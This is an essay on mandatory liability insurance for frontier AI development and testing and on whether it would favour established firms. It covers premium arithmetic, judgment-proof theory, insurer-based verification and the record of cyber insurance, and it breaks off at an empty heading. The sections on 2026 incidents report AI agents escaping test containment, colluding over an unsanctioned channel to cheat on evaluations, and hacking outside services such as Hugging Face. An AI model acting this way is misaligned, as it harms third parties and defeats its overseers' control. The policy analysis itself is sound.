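# Mandatory Insurance for Frontier AI Development and Evaluation, and Whether It Would Favour Established Firms

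## How liability insurance works, and what can go wrong before a model is released

Mandatory liability insurance for frontier AI is a proposed rule that would require any company building the most capable AI models to insure against the harm it might do to other people. The law already requires drivers and nuclear plant operators to hold such insurance. Much of the public argument about AI harm concerns released products, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or a model that a customer uses for fraud. The broader insurance proposals also cover internal development and evaluation, meaning the training, testing and in-house use of a model before or apart from its release.

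Supporters hope that insurers, with their own money at stake, would press developers to be careful. Sceptics reply that insurers know too little about AI to do that. A separate objection is that a premium that an established firm (a developer already at the frontier, with large revenue or assets) can easily afford might keep out an entrant still trying to reach the frontier. Nobody has studied mandatory AI insurance in operation, so most of the evidence is theory, analogy with other industries and observation of the insurance market.

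### What the insurer pays, and what it charges

Liability insurance covers what the insured owes to others, while property insurance covers the insured's own losses. An invented example shows how the parts of a policy work together.

Suppose a small AI developer buys a policy for one year. Its insurer thinks there is a 2% chance during the year of a moderate accident that does $3 million of damage to outsiders, and a 0.5% chance of a severe one that does $12.5 million. The developer pays the first $500,000 of any loss (the deductible), and the insurer pays up to $10 million above that (the limit). After a moderate accident, the insurer pays $2.5 million. After a severe one, it pays the full $10 million, and the developer pays the remaining $2 million on top of the deductible.

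The insurer's expected loss is therefore 2% of $2.5 million plus 0.5% of $10 million, or $100,000 a year. To stay in business, it must also charge for assessing the developer, selling the policy and handling claims, which might cost $40,000. A severe accident would cost the insurer a hundred times its expected annual loss, so it needs reserves beyond the premiums it collects, and the investors who supply them want a return. The premium covers that return through a capital charge. Suppose the insurer sets aside $1 million for this policy, which is less than the limit because its many policies seldom all produce claims in the same year. If investors want 8%, the capital charge is $80,000.

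The last component is the ambiguity loading, an extra charge that the insurer adds because it does not know the probability of loss. The 0.5% in the example is a guess. If the true figure were 1.5%, the expected loss would double to $200,000, and a cautious insurer might add $80,000 against that possibility. The sum then runs:

Premium = $100,000 expected loss + $40,000 costs + $80,000 capital charge + $80,000 ambiguity loading = $300,000

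The premium is 3% of the policy limit, a ratio called the rate on line. The insurer's expected loss accounts for one-third of the premium.

Exclusions can matter more than any of these numbers because they remove a whole kind of loss from the policy. A developer with a $10 million limit and an exclusion for AI-related harm has no insurance against that harm. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their risk. If the developer's insurer bought reinsurance for everything above $4 million of any claim, a covered $10 million claim would cost the insurer $4 million and the reinsurer $6 million. If reinsurers refuse to cover a hazard, ordinary insurers tend to offer low limits or no cover at all.

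Policies also differ in which year's cover applies to a loss. Under an "occurrence" policy, the insurer that provided cover when the harm happened pays, however late the claim. Under a "claims-made" policy, the insurer providing cover when the victim makes the claim pays. This difference determines who pays for harm that goes unnoticed for months, as some of the AI incidents of 2026 did.

Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because someone else bears the loss. This is called moral hazard. With the policy, the developer pays $500,000 for a moderate accident instead of $3 million, so it has less reason to spend money on extra monitoring. Another problem is adverse selection, which occurs when the insurer cannot tell risks apart and those at highest risk tend to buy the most insurance. If every developer is charged the same $300,000 premium, the careful ones will tend to decline coverage,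 leaving the insurer with the riskier ones.

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. A developer worth $5 million would lose the same $5 million in a $12.5 million accident as in a $12.5 billion one, so liability beyond its assets does not deter it. The argument for making insurance mandatory starts from this problem.

### When a developer owes compensation

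A liability insurer pays only if the insured is legally liable, which depends on whether a court applies negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the injured party must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. US courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to sellers of defective products.

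The example above assumed strict liability, because the insurer paid after every accident. If the rule were negligence, and victims could prove carelessness in only half of the accidents, the expected loss would fall to $50,000, though the insurer would spend more on lawyers. The insurer would also have to predict what a judge or jury will later think a reasonable developer should have done, and there is no settled answer for a practice as new as testing autonomous AI systems.

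Strict liability and negligence both fit awkwardly with internal work on a model. Strict product liability applies to sellers of a product, and developers don't sell research prototypes. A victim who wanted strict liability for a testing accident would probably have to persuade a court that the testing itself was an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. In negligence cases, courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, which is mostly what a company suffers when its systems are hacked.

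### How testing harms outsiders

A model can harm outsiders before it is released, partly because of how it is tested. To find out how dangerous a model could be, a developer has to give it hard tasks and run it without the filters and monitoring that would normally restrict it. The version being tested is therefore less restrained than the product, and the developer does not yet know what it can do. If the closed test environment fails to contain the model, the people affected have no contract with the developer and have had no chance to protect themselves.

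Two disclosures in July 2026 documented real cases of this. The larger case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems when the models escaped their closed environment and reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents (copies of a model, each working through a long task on its own) ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents were looking for ways to pass OpenAI's test.

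Besides affecting Hugging Face, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that the models entered during the incident. It reported no effect on its own customers' data.

There is some independent evidence of the episode's scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary with the same title, that from 7 to 13 July about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation used an unsanctioned channel to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them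 joined the attack. An internal research model was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model in the test, for roughly 5%.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or the extent of the security compromise. Their report therefore supports the figures on how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. An insurer would most want to know the amount of damage the agents did, which the report does not independently establish.

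Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff traced the attack to their models the next day. On 21 July, more than a week after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made its role public. Agents had begun leaving each other unauthorised messages during training as early as 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed such messages, along with forbidden internet access, in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the company's technical report as an account of warnings missed and not acted on. A claimant would use this history to argue negligence, but it would hardly matter under strict liability.

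After OpenAI's announcement, the rival developer Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, states that in six of these runs its models had broken into real systems belonging to three outside organisations in total. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

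In the case Anthropic considers most serious, a model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published harmful software that stayed available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then took and used. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

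The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents on 24 July and tried to notify the victims on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. When harm goes undiscovered for three months, the choice between an occurrence policy and a claims-made policy could determine which insurer pays, or whether any does.

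Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, and contrasts them with OpenAI's, where the models found their own way out. This is the company's own judgement, but it is consistent with the facts the company reports. The distinction may not do much to protect a developer from a victim's claim. Mistakenly leaving a test machine connected to the internet is a more familiar kind of carelessness than failing to foresee what a new model would invent, so it may be easier to prove. Anthropic also wrote that measures on its own side and on Irregular's could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A court might therefore have to divide the blame between the two firms, and a rule that required only developers to insure would not cover the contractor's share.

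### The legal position in late 2026

Victims can already sue over accidents like these under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and at least one prominent proposal to protect developers would preserve that right. Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on technology policy, has proposed that developers could opt in to certification by licensed private bodies. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims when a customer misuses a model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The immunity would not cover harm from the developer's own conduct. Ball accepts, for example, that a developer could, and probably should, face liability if a model escapes during a test of its autonomy and starts defrauding strangers online. Under his scheme, an insurer might have little customer misuse left to cover, and internal use would make up a larger share of the remaining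 risk.

California is testing a different legal route. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. The state claims OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it has disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the case is in San Francisco Superior Court, and the state wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices. NPR also mentions monetary damages.

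These remain allegations. Even if California wins, the case may reveal little about insurance, because liability policies compensate injured parties and commonly do not pay penalties or the cost of obeying a court order. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) also quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Insurers often refuse to cover harm that the insured intended or expected, so this allegation could give an insurer grounds to dispute a claim.

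The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July. OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype it never meant to release, and the difference matters for any rule that applies only on release. Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June over ChatGPT, a released product, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists both negligence and strict liability among the grounds. A ruling in that case could show how a court treats strict liability for a chatbot on sale, but it would bear only indirectly on testing.

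Legislation has so far concentrated on disclosure and oversight. SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, with civil penalties for violations. CalMatters explains "catastrophic" as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage. Based on what the developers involved have published, the July incidents came nowhere near that threshold. Compensation for them is left to the general law.

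Several proposals in Congress from the autumn would change who can sue or what care the law expects. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, from 11 September, describes talks on a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The same measure would stop states enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions, though what would count as reasonable was unclear. It also reported that President Trump had suggested he would not sign new AI rules. A written federal standard might make negligence easier for insurers to price, but the effect would depend heavily on whether the limit on state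 laws also covered ordinary tort suits, which Reuters did not report.

Other members of Congress sought to expand liability directly. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reported a bipartisan push on 30 September to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reported that on 7 October a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Such changes would raise the expected loss on any liability policy, whether or not insurance was mandatory.

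Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note of 5 November. Anthropic based the bill on its June framework, which covers a developer only if its models are very large and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so most entrants would be exempt. The law firm described the draft as one of several competing proposals before Congress. Any federal bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the present Congress ends.

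The newest proposals come from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom published an 85-page set of recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them as state safety standards, independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' longer list includes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Faster and fuller reporting would help insurers, who have few recorded losses so far on which to base prices.

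Neither list includes a duty to insure, and the published descriptions of SB 53, the Senate talks, the liability drafts and Anthropic's bill do not mention one. Insurance is therefore probably not a main requirement of any of them, but it may still appear in the full texts, since summaries leave things out and several of the federal texts are still changing. California legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

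## The case for requiring AI developers to carry insurance

The main economic argument for compulsory insurance long predates the AI industry. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility cannot lose more than it owns. It might therefore build a plant whose expected harm outweighs its benefits, and might also spend too little on running it safely.

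### The judgment-proof argument in numbers

Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Since the developer can pay no more than $10 billion, its expected liability is only $10 million a year, and the victims bear the other $90 million.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure the part of any loss between $10 billion and $50 billion. A fair premium, which equals the expected loss with nothing added for costs or profit, is 0.1% of $40 billion, or $40 million a year. The developer then bears $10 million in expected liability and $40 million in premium, or $50 million of the $100 million.

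Mandatory insurance changes which projects are worth starting. If risky work would earn $30 million a year, an uninsured developer would go ahead because it expects to bear only $10 million of the cost. An insured developer would lose money on the work and stop, which is better because the expected harm is $100 million. The insurer can bring this about without knowing how careful the particular developer is, as long as the premium is right on average.

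Getting the developer to take more care is harder. Suppose that better containment of test environments would cost $20 million a year and halve the chance of an accident, preventing $50 million of expected harm. The containment is worth buying, but an uninsured developer would save only $5 million in expected liability, so it would not buy it. If an insurer checks the containment and halves the premium in return, the developer saves another $20 million, or $25 million in total, and buys it. But if the insurer charges $40 million whatever the developer does, the saving is again only $5 million, so the developer does not buy the containment and the insurance has not made it any safer.

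Insurance can even weaken a developer's incentive to take care. Without it, the developer in the example still has $10 billion of its own at stake, but a policy that paid from the first dollar at a fixed premium would leave it with nothing at stake. In Shavell's model, firms legally required to buy full cover take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and none if they cannot. He expected insurers to be good at checking safety devices, which they can inspect cheaply, and bad at checking behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its operators. An AI developer's safety depends on both. An insurer could probably verify that a test network has no route to the internet, but would find it much harder to judge whether staff will act on a warning. OpenAI's staff missed several warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

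The same reasoning explains why a developer that cared only about its own expected costs would not buy this cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. The AI developer would spend its entire $40 million on such losses.

Limited assets distort a developer's decisions about care less under negligence than under strict liability, because a negligence rule imposes no liability on a developer that takes due care. Suppose the better containment cost $8 million. Under strict liability, the uninsured developer would still refuse to buy it, because it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $5 million. Under negligence, the developer would buy it, because meeting the standard of due care would remove the whole $10 million of expected liability. This works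 only if developers know what a court will count as due care, which is still unsettled for AI testing.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared compulsory insurance with a simpler rule that only parties with enough assets may take part in a dangerous activity. A $50 billion asset requirement would shut out the developer in the example, while an insurance requirement would let it continue for $40 million a year. Shavell proved that the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care a firm takes. If they cannot, either could be better, because an asset requirement leaves a firm's own money fully at risk. He also found that the best level of required coverage may be well below the full harm, since some parties cannot afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than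 the harm it risks. Firms that can borrow against future profits avoid this problem.

Shavell also thinks these requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers will pay less for a product they know to be dangerous. That objection doesn't apply to internal AI testing, where the victims of an accident would be outsiders, who have no such influence over the developer.

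All these results come from theoretical models. The models assume that insurers know how the probability of harm depends on care and that premiums equal exactly the expected loss, but neither assumption holds for AI.

### An insurer in place of a paid verifier

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has written the most detailed recent plan for applying this theory to AI. He published it in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. He presented it as an alternative to independent verification organisations, the licensed private certifiers in Dean Ball's scheme. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed a similar idea under the name "regulatory markets". The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House in July, would require the largest developers to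 hire independent verification organisations. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme with up to five of these organisations.

Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that judge them, so a strict verifier would lose clients to a lenient one. He compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a favourable rating. Supporters of verification reply that a regulator could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. Weil answers that the regulator would then need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements, and the reason for using private verifiers was that governments lack that expertise.

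California has since approved a verification bill, SB 813, which Weil wrote had failed. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the governor approved it on 9 September. The law directs the state to set up a system for qualifying and designating verification organisations, as ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports. An earlier version might have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, but published accounts of the final law mention neither such protection nor a duty to insure.

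Weil's complaint that a liability shield encourages developers to do only what earns the shield probably does not apply to the signed law. His concern about conflicts of interest may still apply, although CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California is therefore trying to control these conflicts through public rules, the approach Weil doubts.

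In Weil's plan, the government would mainly set the minimum cover that developers must carry in different circumstances and check that insurers follow the usual rules on solvency and conduct. It would not have to decide which models are safe.

The insurer would make that assessment before offering cover, based on how much computing power the developer uses to train its models, how the models perform in capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys them. It could employ the same specialists as a verification organisation or hire an independent firm, which would then work for a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The insurer would attach safety conditions to the policy and could require fixes during the year for cover to continue. Weil regards the ambiguity loading as a tax on opacity, which developers could reduce by making their systems easier to evaluate.

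Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's operations as a whole rather than particular models. Weil compares this with workers' compensation insurance, where the insurer sets the premium from estimated payroll and adjusts it at the end of the year. The existing policy would cover ordinary model updates, but a large change would require new underwriting. His examples are a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers anyone would need to run it), and the discovery of capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

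The training-run trigger matters most for internal development because it applies before there is a product. A rule that applied only on release would have missed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But when a training run starts, nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so the insurer would have to rely on the developer to report promptly if the model turned out more capable than expected.

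Developers would choose and pay their insurers too, so they would still have a reason to look for a lenient one. But while a verifier that passes a dangerous developer risks its reputation and its licence, an insurer also has to pay the victims. The prospect of paying claims discourages leniency most when accidents are frequent enough to expose bad judgement quickly. An insurer that undercharged for an accident with a 0.1% annual chance could collect premiums for decades before anyone found out. Weil warns that bearing risk is not enough to ensure good verification. He wants developers to keep paying part of each loss, and insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover.

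### The precedent of Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of independent verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety certifier whose mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet people trust the results. Weil thinks its history supports his own plan. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. He says it earned its authority during the decades when it answered to those insurers. He argues that payment by manufacturers works today because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they demand serious testing. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who aren't the developer's customers and have little influence on what it sells.

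This history shows that insurers can have good reason to pay for honest testing. But the certifier has kept its reputation while being paid by manufacturers, which is some evidence for the rival model. Weil's explanation is plausible, though electrical fires also spread to neighbours who never bought the faulty product.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests and rates cars, is a closer match for his plan because car insurers still fund it. Cristian Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers founded it in 1959, nearly a decade before federal action on car safety, and that it developed crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance business that develops safety standards, audits and risk models, and Trout works for it.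 All three therefore have a commercial interest in the idea that insurance makes AI safer. Trout acknowledged in a longer article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), that such cooperation between insurers is the exception.

### When a developer cannot afford the premium

One concern is that some developers could not pay. Weil writes that if a company has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford the premium for its practices, "that is the system working". The $30 million project in the earlier example illustrates his point, since its expected harm was $100 million and so society was better off without it.

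His reply depends on the premium being close to the expected harm. In the small policy used earlier to introduce the parts of a premium, the full price was three times the expected loss. At that ratio, the $40 million premium here would become $120 million, and the developer's own $10 million of expected liability would bring its total to $130 million. It would then have to abandon a project worth $110 million, even though the project was worth more than the $100 million of harm it risked. A developer may therefore be unable to afford the premium because the work is too dangerous, or only because insuring it is expensive.

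A premium can also be too low, because it reflects only the harm a court would make the developer pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a group advising the state on AI policy. They argued that compulsory insurance would stop tracking risk if gaps in the law, new immunities or weak enforcement left developers free of liability. If victims in the example could win only half of their cases, the fair premium would fall from $40 million to $20 million, and the reward for taking care would also halve. Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, which could make premiums too low for hacking accidents. Weil's plan gives developers no immunity, but it does not by itself fill existing gaps in the law.

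In the same comments, Weil and Arnold compared liability with a carbon price, because both make companies pay for harm they cause to others. They rejected a direct tax on AI risk because nobody can feasibly measure that risk before the harm occurs. This is a difficulty for Weil's later plan, since an insurer that charges according to risk has to attempt something very similar. Weil answered in 2026 that an insurer can work without a precise probability if it sets a price at which it is willing to provide cover, and sets it cautiously where evidence is limited. Competition might correct some errors that a tax would leave in place, because an insurer that gets the price wrong loses money or customers, while a tax office does not.

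### Market failures beyond limited assets

The judgment-proof argument applies more to small developers than to large ones. Trout asked which companies could pay a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were losing money in 2025 but might have been able to raise more from investors. Both companies' revenues have multiplied since then.

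Weil treats even the largest developers as judgment-proof because he has in mind larger accidents, whose damage would far exceed the value of an AI company's assets. The two views are compatible, because the largest firms could pay the victims of a $20 billion accident without insurance but not those of a $1 trillion accident. On Trout's estimate, however, no insurer would sell them enough cover for the larger accident. The judgment-proof argument for a mandate is therefore strongest for firms with much less than $20 billion, mostly entrants.

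For this reason Trout bases most of his case on other market failures. He focuses on accidents that cause more than $100 million of harm to outsiders, where customers' preferences do little to reward safety. One of his examples, written before the incidents of July 2026, was a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. He states that AIUC did not fund the research. Some of his conclusions are also inconvenient for an insurance business. He finds that the largest developers are probably solvent, and he sees little reason to require insurance for everyday accidents with AI products.

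One of the failures Trout identifies is the race for market share. A developer that expects the leader to take most of the market will fund whatever research secures an advantage soonest, and safety research may lose out. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which firms that fear commercial failure more than lawsuits take even less care than would be expected from their limited assets. He accepts that fair premiums alone would not remove the pressure to be first, because developers would still face the same trade-off between speed and safety. Insurers would have to enforce their own safety rules or pay for safety research, and even then he expects them to secure only a minimum standard. The evidence from other industries is thin. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted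 it.

Safety research is also expensive to start and easy for rivals to copy. Suppose a new monitoring technique would cost $30 million to develop and cut expected losses by $10 million at each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five could profitably fund it, because it would save $50 million in claims. This works only if one insurer, or a group acting together, covers most of the industry, which is one reason Trout favours a single specialised insurer.

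Developers also share a reputation, so one developer's accident could damage all the others. Trout worries about an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 American reactor accident that helped turn the public against nuclear power. But each developer has reason to count only its own losses, not its rivals', when deciding how careful to be. A normal liability policy would not cover the damage to rivals' reputations, so the premium would not include it. An insurer that covered the whole industry would have a reason to prevent such an accident, since it would lose business if the industry shrank.

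Founders may also underestimate the danger. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, called this a form of the winner's curse. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, and the most successful AI developers may similarly be those that most underestimate the risk. If the founder in the running example thinks the annual chance of disaster is 0.01% when it is really 0.1%, the founder will estimate the company's expected liability at $1 million. The insurer charges $40 million whatever the founder believes. That bill also comes every year, so it matters even to managers who expect to leave before any rare accident happens.

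This helps only if insurers judge the risk better than founders do. Trout thinks they would, because estimating losses is their business and regulators test whether they could survive a bad year. European rules, for example, require insurers to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of getting through a year. The accident in the example has a 0.1% annual chance, below the 0.5% chance of failure the rule allows, so the rule alone would not force an insurer to prepare for it.

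Making insurance compulsory would also prevent adverse selection, since careful developers could not drop out. Trout counted this as an advantage in 2024 but was more cautious by 2025. In some insurance markets, anxious people buy cover and overconfident people go without, so a mandate in such a market could make the careful subsidise the reckless. Trout thinks it is unclear whether firms behave this way. Premiums that reflected each developer's risk would reduce the subsidy.

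### Catastrophes that no insurer can cover

Weil accepts that insurance cannot cover the worst AI accidents. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and says that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more, which no pool of private capital could pay.

Such catastrophes would barely affect the premium either, because the insurer's own losses are limited. In the example, it owes $40 billion whether the accident does $50 billion of harm or $16 trillion. A precaution that reduced the worst case from $16 trillion to $1 trillion would save it nothing. Weil concedes that, for these risks, insurers would have no more at stake than the paid auditors he wants them to replace. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep targeted public oversight of risks the premium does not reflect. That oversight would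 require some of the public expertise that the rest of his plan is meant to make unnecessary. He also suggests that developers share losses above the insurable level, with a government backstop.

Weil still thinks compulsory insurance would make catastrophes less likely, because protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do can prevent both small accidents and very large ones. His example is the Hugging Face attack, which involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. He expects the worst accidents to involve the same failures. Small and very large accidents probably do share many causes when models escape control. This is less obvious when a model helps someone make a biological weapon, where there may be few smaller insured losses to give the insurer a reason to act.

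Weil has also argued that courts should award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe the developer's practices almost caused. A developer that has avoided disaster is still solvent, so it can pay at least part of such an award. To set the amount, the court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been and how much harm it would have done.

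## The case that insurers would do little to make AI development safer

Weil's plan depends on insurers telling careful developers from careless ones and charging them accordingly. Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, doubt that insurers would manage this. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they predict that insurers would base premiums on crude measures such as a firm's size and industry. Such premiums might keep insurers solvent, but developers would learn that spending on safety does not lower them.

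Sceptics base their case on the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches, hacking and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. People notified that their data had been stolen began to sue, and insurers sold companies cover for the legal costs. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security met experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials and insurers hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, give discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could.

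The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made a general case of this kind the same year. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, they argued that regulators usually have no better information than anyone else and are not paid for performance.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of US firms with cyber insurance at four million or more in 2020, double the 2016 figure. But it also notes that earlier researchers saw little effect on what companies do to prevent attacks.

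### Moral hazard and the insurer's response

The sceptics also argue, more generally, that most of what insurers do for safety only undoes part of the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout associates this argument with *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, a 2022 article by Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham.

Suppose an uninsured developer has a 1% chance each year of a serious accident. Once insured, it takes less care, and the chance rises to 1.5%. The insurer then inspects its test systems, which lowers the chance to 1.2%. The inspection has reduced the risk, but the developer is still more dangerous than it was without insurance.

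Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replied to Schwarcz and Wolff. He accepts that moral hazard is a danger but thinks insurers can more than offset it where firms were already taking too little care. A developer that is racing its rivals, or that could not pay for a large accident anyway, already takes less care, so insurance has less of an effect on how careful it is. Its risk might stay at 1% when it buys insurance, and the same inspection might then bring it down to 0.7%.

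Trout's examples include workers' compensation. After US law made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery improved over the same years, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to insurers. Workplace injuries are also frequent and hard to hide. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, accept that insurers could probably handle AI risks of that sort, such as self-driving car crashes. They are much more doubtful about AI agents, whose failures are more varied and harder for outsiders to observe. Most accidents during internal testing are also hard for outsiders to observe.

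### Cutting claims without cutting accidents

An insurer can reduce its own losses without making anyone safer. In the earlier example of a $10 million policy, a severe accident with a 0.5% annual chance cost the insurer $50,000 a year in expected claims. An inspection that halved the chance would save the insurer $25,000 and might cost $100,000. Excluding severe accidents from the policy would save the whole $50,000 at almost no cost. The accident would be just as likely, but the developer or the victims would pay for it.

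Cyber insurers have relied heavily on exclusions and limits on cover. Many of their customers use the same operating systems and cloud providers, so one failure could lead thousands of them to claim at once. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, many insurers responded by excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, and by strictly limiting how much cover they sold.

Exclusions also create costs, because customers dispute them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), an analysis by a Washington think tank, describes a $1.4 billion dispute over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the drug company Merck's losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The two sides did not settle until January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. CSIS also reports Schwarcz and Wolff's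 finding that insurers routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed the criminals. Paying a ransom may be the cheapest way to settle a claim, even if it encourages more attacks.

This part of the cyber record may be a poor guide to a mandate, because cyber insurance was voluntary and insurers could decide what to sell. If the law required $50 billion of cover for testing accidents, an insurer could not exclude them or offer $10 million instead. It would have to raise its price, make the developer safer or refuse to sell. Trout expects that, without such a rule, insurers alerted to catastrophic AI risk would write new exclusions. Many were already filing AI exclusions in 2026.

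### Prices based on size and industry

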